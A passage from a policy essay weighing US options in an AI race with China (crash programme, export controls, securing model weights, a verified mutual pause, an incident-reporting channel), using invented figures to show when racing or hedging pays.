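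World One may still be more likely than it looks. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 30 per cent, the chance that copying is hard at 40 per cent, and the chance that China is racing at 30 per cent. If the three were independent, the chance of World One would be less than 4 per cent. But very fast progress would leave followers less time to copy and give China more reason to race. If superintelligence raised each of the other two chances to 70 per cent, the chance of World One would be almost 15 per cent.

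The framework has two gaps. It treats superintelligence as the case in which even a narrow lead could be decisive, but James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons might prevent a country with superintelligence from dominating China. The framework also has no axis for whether anyone could control superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding one, to separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence, if superintelligence comes within reach. By then Washington would have made many of the choices that depend on whether it can be controlled.

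### When racing pays

An example with invented figures can show how likely a decisive outcome must be before racing is worthwhile, which the eight worlds don't. Suppose racing raises the American chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and being first is worth 100 if AI proves decisive and 5 if it doesn't. The harm from racing is 15 in the decisive case, where it may bring war or loss of control, and 3 in the other, where it mostly wastes money and attention.

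If AI is decisive, racing gains 0.2 × 100 − 15, or 5. If it isn't, racing gains 0.2 × 5 − 3, which is a loss of 2. With *p* as the probability that AI is decisive, racing pays when

5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0,

so *p* has to be above two sevenths, or about 29 per cent. The threshold changes quickly with the cost of racing in the decisive case.

| Cost of racing if AI is decisive | Net gain if AI is decisive | Racing pays if *p* is above |
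|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17% |
| 15 | 5 | 29% |
| 18 | 2 | 50% |
| 25 | −5 | Never |

Among opponents of racing, advocates of adoption think *p* is well below 29 per cent. Those who stress the danger think the cost is nearer 25 than 15, and Katzke and Futerman expect it to rise with the prize.

News that AI progress is accelerating should therefore make the two groups disagree more. A sceptic who had put *p* at 10 per cent might raise it to 40 and begin to favour racing. Someone who put the cost at 25 would oppose racing more strongly, because racing now looks more likely to lose 5 than to lose 2.

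The figure of 0.2 is also disputable. American companies are already racing, and Sullivan and Feldman point out that the government neither owns the leading laboratories nor decides what they build. A crash programme would have to improve on what the companies would do anyway. If it raised the chance of being first by 0.15 or less, it would never be worthwhile in this example, even with the cost at 15. Dan Hendrycks, a proponent of deterrence by sabotage, told Lawfare that a Manhattan Project no longer looked like a robust strategy, because neither country could count on a substantial lead.

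### Comparing the policies

Racing involves more than one decision, and some of the measures associated with it make sense even without racing. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports strong agreement among expert panels on "no-regrets" actions that improve preparedness. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, defines more exactly what qualifies. Among other tests, a policy should have few downsides or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates its own research, should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.

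| Policy | If AI compounds | If AI levels off | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash programme | Largest gain and largest danger | Mostly wasted | China's response, concentrated power |
| Faster diffusion | Useful, but makes AI harder to restrain | Main source of gain | Dependence on AI, published models |
| Export controls | Slow China when it matters most | Lose value as China makes its own chips | Growth of China's chip industry |
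| Securing model weights | Essential to keeping a lead | Still useful against theft | Little |
| A lead spent on slowing down | Buys time for safety | Delays some benefits | The months spent |
| Verified mutual pause | Most valuable, if it holds | Delays benefits for little | Little, if both sides can restart |
| Incident channel | Useful | Useful | Almost nothing |

#### Crash programme

A government project depends more than any other policy in the table on guessing right about the ceiling. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh allows that such a project could calm the rivalry between American companies. But he thinks it could easily put too much power in a few hands, and he doubts it would solve alignment unless people who prioritized alignment designed and led it. If AI levelled off after the project had started, Washington could close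 it, but could not easily persuade China to close whatever it had started in response.

A crash programme would leave behind useful infrastructure, such as power lines and data centres, but Washington can get that without declaring a race. Fist and colleagues recommend faster permits for transmission lines, which now take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build. They also recommend special zones for data centres in towns that agree to host them in exchange for guaranteed benefits. More electricity would be useful even if AI progress levelled off.

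#### Faster diffusion

Wider use of AI brings gains in both cases, but a country keeps more of them if it also limits the damage. Jackson (2026) argues in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that accidents and misuse will be a normal part of life with AI, so countries should compete on the gains left after subtracting the damage. Suppose two countries could each gain 100 a year from AI, but the first loses 20 a year to incidents and the second only 10. If the first starts a year earlier, the second draws level nine years after the first started, then pulls ahead. This holds only if the first country can't use AI to make its lead permanent, so the argument applies mainly to the levelling-off case. Spending on recovery from cyberattacks or accidents is also worthwhile in the other case, where the attacks would be worse.

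Some forms of diffusion are irreversible. In World Seven, Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might do best to open-source safe versions of key systems, because rivals would copy them anyway. If progress then resumed and copying became hard, nobody could recall the published weights. Selling access to a model that stays on American servers is easier to reverse.

#### Export controls

The Commerce Department can rescind a chip rule in a day, but it can't undo the rule's effects. Marsh, like others, thinks controls on chips are most useful if the decisive years come soon. He adds that they encourage smuggling, which would leave more hidden chips for inspectors to find under a future agreement. He thinks controls on chipmaking equipment are somewhat more promising, though in the long run they may speed up China's own equipment industry. A decision to sell is also hard to reverse, since Washington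 can't take back chips a Chinese company has already installed.

Fist and colleagues want tighter controls because they think the American lead, which they put at eight months, could grow to more than two years. Stopping distillation would add about seven months, by an industry estimate, and better chip controls would add "several" more. The total reaches two years only if "several" means at least nine, or if faster construction of American data centres, for which they give no figure, makes up the difference. They concede that a two-year lead would be fragile. Someone could steal the best model's weights, and the compute needed to train a model of a given ability may be falling tenfold or more each year, so dangerous capabilities would eventually spread anyway.

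#### Securing model weights

Most other plans that rely on a lead therefore depend on protecting model weights. This protection is also fairly cheap. Fist and colleagues cite RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a prototype data centre that could resist the most capable state hackers, and $277–345 million for a larger one. If AI levelled off, the same protection would still keep criminals from stealing a company's models.

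Marsh is less sure about tightening security. Poor security works a little like openness, because a rival that can see inside American laboratories is less likely to imagine something worse. A company that expects its next model to be stolen also has less reason to hurry. Losing these benefits is a real drawback of better security, but inspections could provide the same reassurance without giving the model away.

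#### A lead spent on slowing down

Under the plan Marsh calls "burn the lead", the government would help American projects get at least a year ahead, then use that year to have AI work on alignment. He prefers this to leaving the companies to race, but ranks it well below an agreement with China because he can't see how the plan would end. The United States might try to impose its will on China or hand control to AI it doesn't fully trust. China might escalate before either happened, or the two countries might make a deal later, when it would be harder to verify.

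If AI levelled off, the delay would have meant some months without better products, and the government could not get those months back. The institute's proposal avoids most of this loss by making the slowdown conditional. Officials and companies would agree on danger thresholds now. If automated research crossed one, companies would move people and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research and the spread of existing AI. If AI never reached a threshold, companies would lose almost nothing. The proposal's weakness is that someone has to detect when a threshold is crossed, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

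#### Verified mutual pause

A pause that both countries could verify would be most valuable in World One, where trust is lowest, but nobody can yet verify one. Fist and colleagues say that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people work on verification technology. The ideas include re-running a small random sample of a data centre's work and using its power consumption to tell what kind of work it is doing. Fist and colleagues propose a contest in which teams sign mock agreements, run real AI work on small clusters of chips, and win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that someone else has cheated.

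In both cases, preparing for a pause is much easier to defend than pausing. Marsh wants a registry of where advanced chips are, and a kit for converting data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones, which would let companies keep serving customers during a pause. He also wants an early, narrow agreement on openness and inspection of large data centres. The preparation would be wasted if AI levelled off, but it would cost little. If Washington delays, there will be more chips to find each year, and more of them will be Chinese-made.

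The pause itself has little official support. President Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA. House Democrat Yassamin Ansari, however, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

#### Incident channel

A line for reporting AI accidents is useful with today's systems and costs almost nothing, so it meets every test for a low-regret policy. But it could end up carrying no reports. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has $15 million a year, against nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. Fist and colleagues want at least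 $84 million for the American centre. In China, the government has ample authority over companies but divides it among several agencies.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to share AI testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would help both governments recognise a dangerous model, whichever country built it.

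### How hedging can fail

The case for keeping options open depends on Washington being able to wait for better evidence and then act on it. In the invented example, with the cost of racing back at 15, suppose the government waits a year to learn whether AI will be decisive. By then, racing would raise the chance of being first by only 0.17, because China will have made progress in the meantime. If AI turns out to be decisive, racing late gains 2 instead of 5. If it doesn't, the government never races and loses nothing. Waiting is then worth 2*p* and is the better choice whenever *p* is below 40 per cent.

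If the year's delay reduces the figure from 0.2 to 0.15, waiting has no benefit, and racing at once is better whenever *p* is above 29 per cent. The figure would fall fastest if a lead compounds, so the strategy works worst when the stakes are highest. This matters less because American companies would keep racing during the year. The government would lose only the extra advantage of a crash programme, which may be small.

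After a year, policymakers might still not know whether there is a ceiling, because growth that will soon level off can look like growth that is about to accelerate sharply. Some officials would also read any result as confirming what they already thought.

The government also has to be able to change course quickly. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that Congress tends to act on complex subjects only after an event such as a catastrophe or heavy job losses, which leaves it "playing catchup". Waiting for signals works poorly with a legislature that responds mainly to disasters. Thresholds would help if Congress gave them legal force before anyone reached them.

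#### How it looks from Beijing

A hedge can also provoke the race it is meant to prepare for. The November rule on remote access to chips was narrow by American standards. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that it exempted some commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, and gave existing data centres 90 days to get licences. China's Foreign Ministry nevertheless called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said it departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Governments routinely protest against trade restrictions, so the language alone doesn't show that Chinese leaders feel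 threatened. But the dispute came two days before Trump met Xi, at a meeting where Washington might have wanted to discuss AI safety.

Other defensive measures can also look threatening. A data centre built to keep out thieves looks much like one built to hide a secret project. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for every world, including World One, but if a plan for a crash programme leaked, Beijing could not easily tell whether it was a precaution or an intention. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to sabotage each other's projects. Resilience is the easiest of these for one country to pursue alone, because stockpiles of medicine and well-patched software don't threaten anyone.

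Marsh points out that strengthening the American position can make a deal more or less likely. A stronger United States may persuade a reluctant China to negotiate, but if both sides are already inclined to agree, making a race safer for Americans may leave them less interested in a deal. He therefore prefers measures that would also help verify an agreement, such as allowing exports of chips whose location can be confirmed. China would have to want these chips, though, and a chip that reports its location to Washington would be harder to sell than the H200, which few Chinese companies are ordering.
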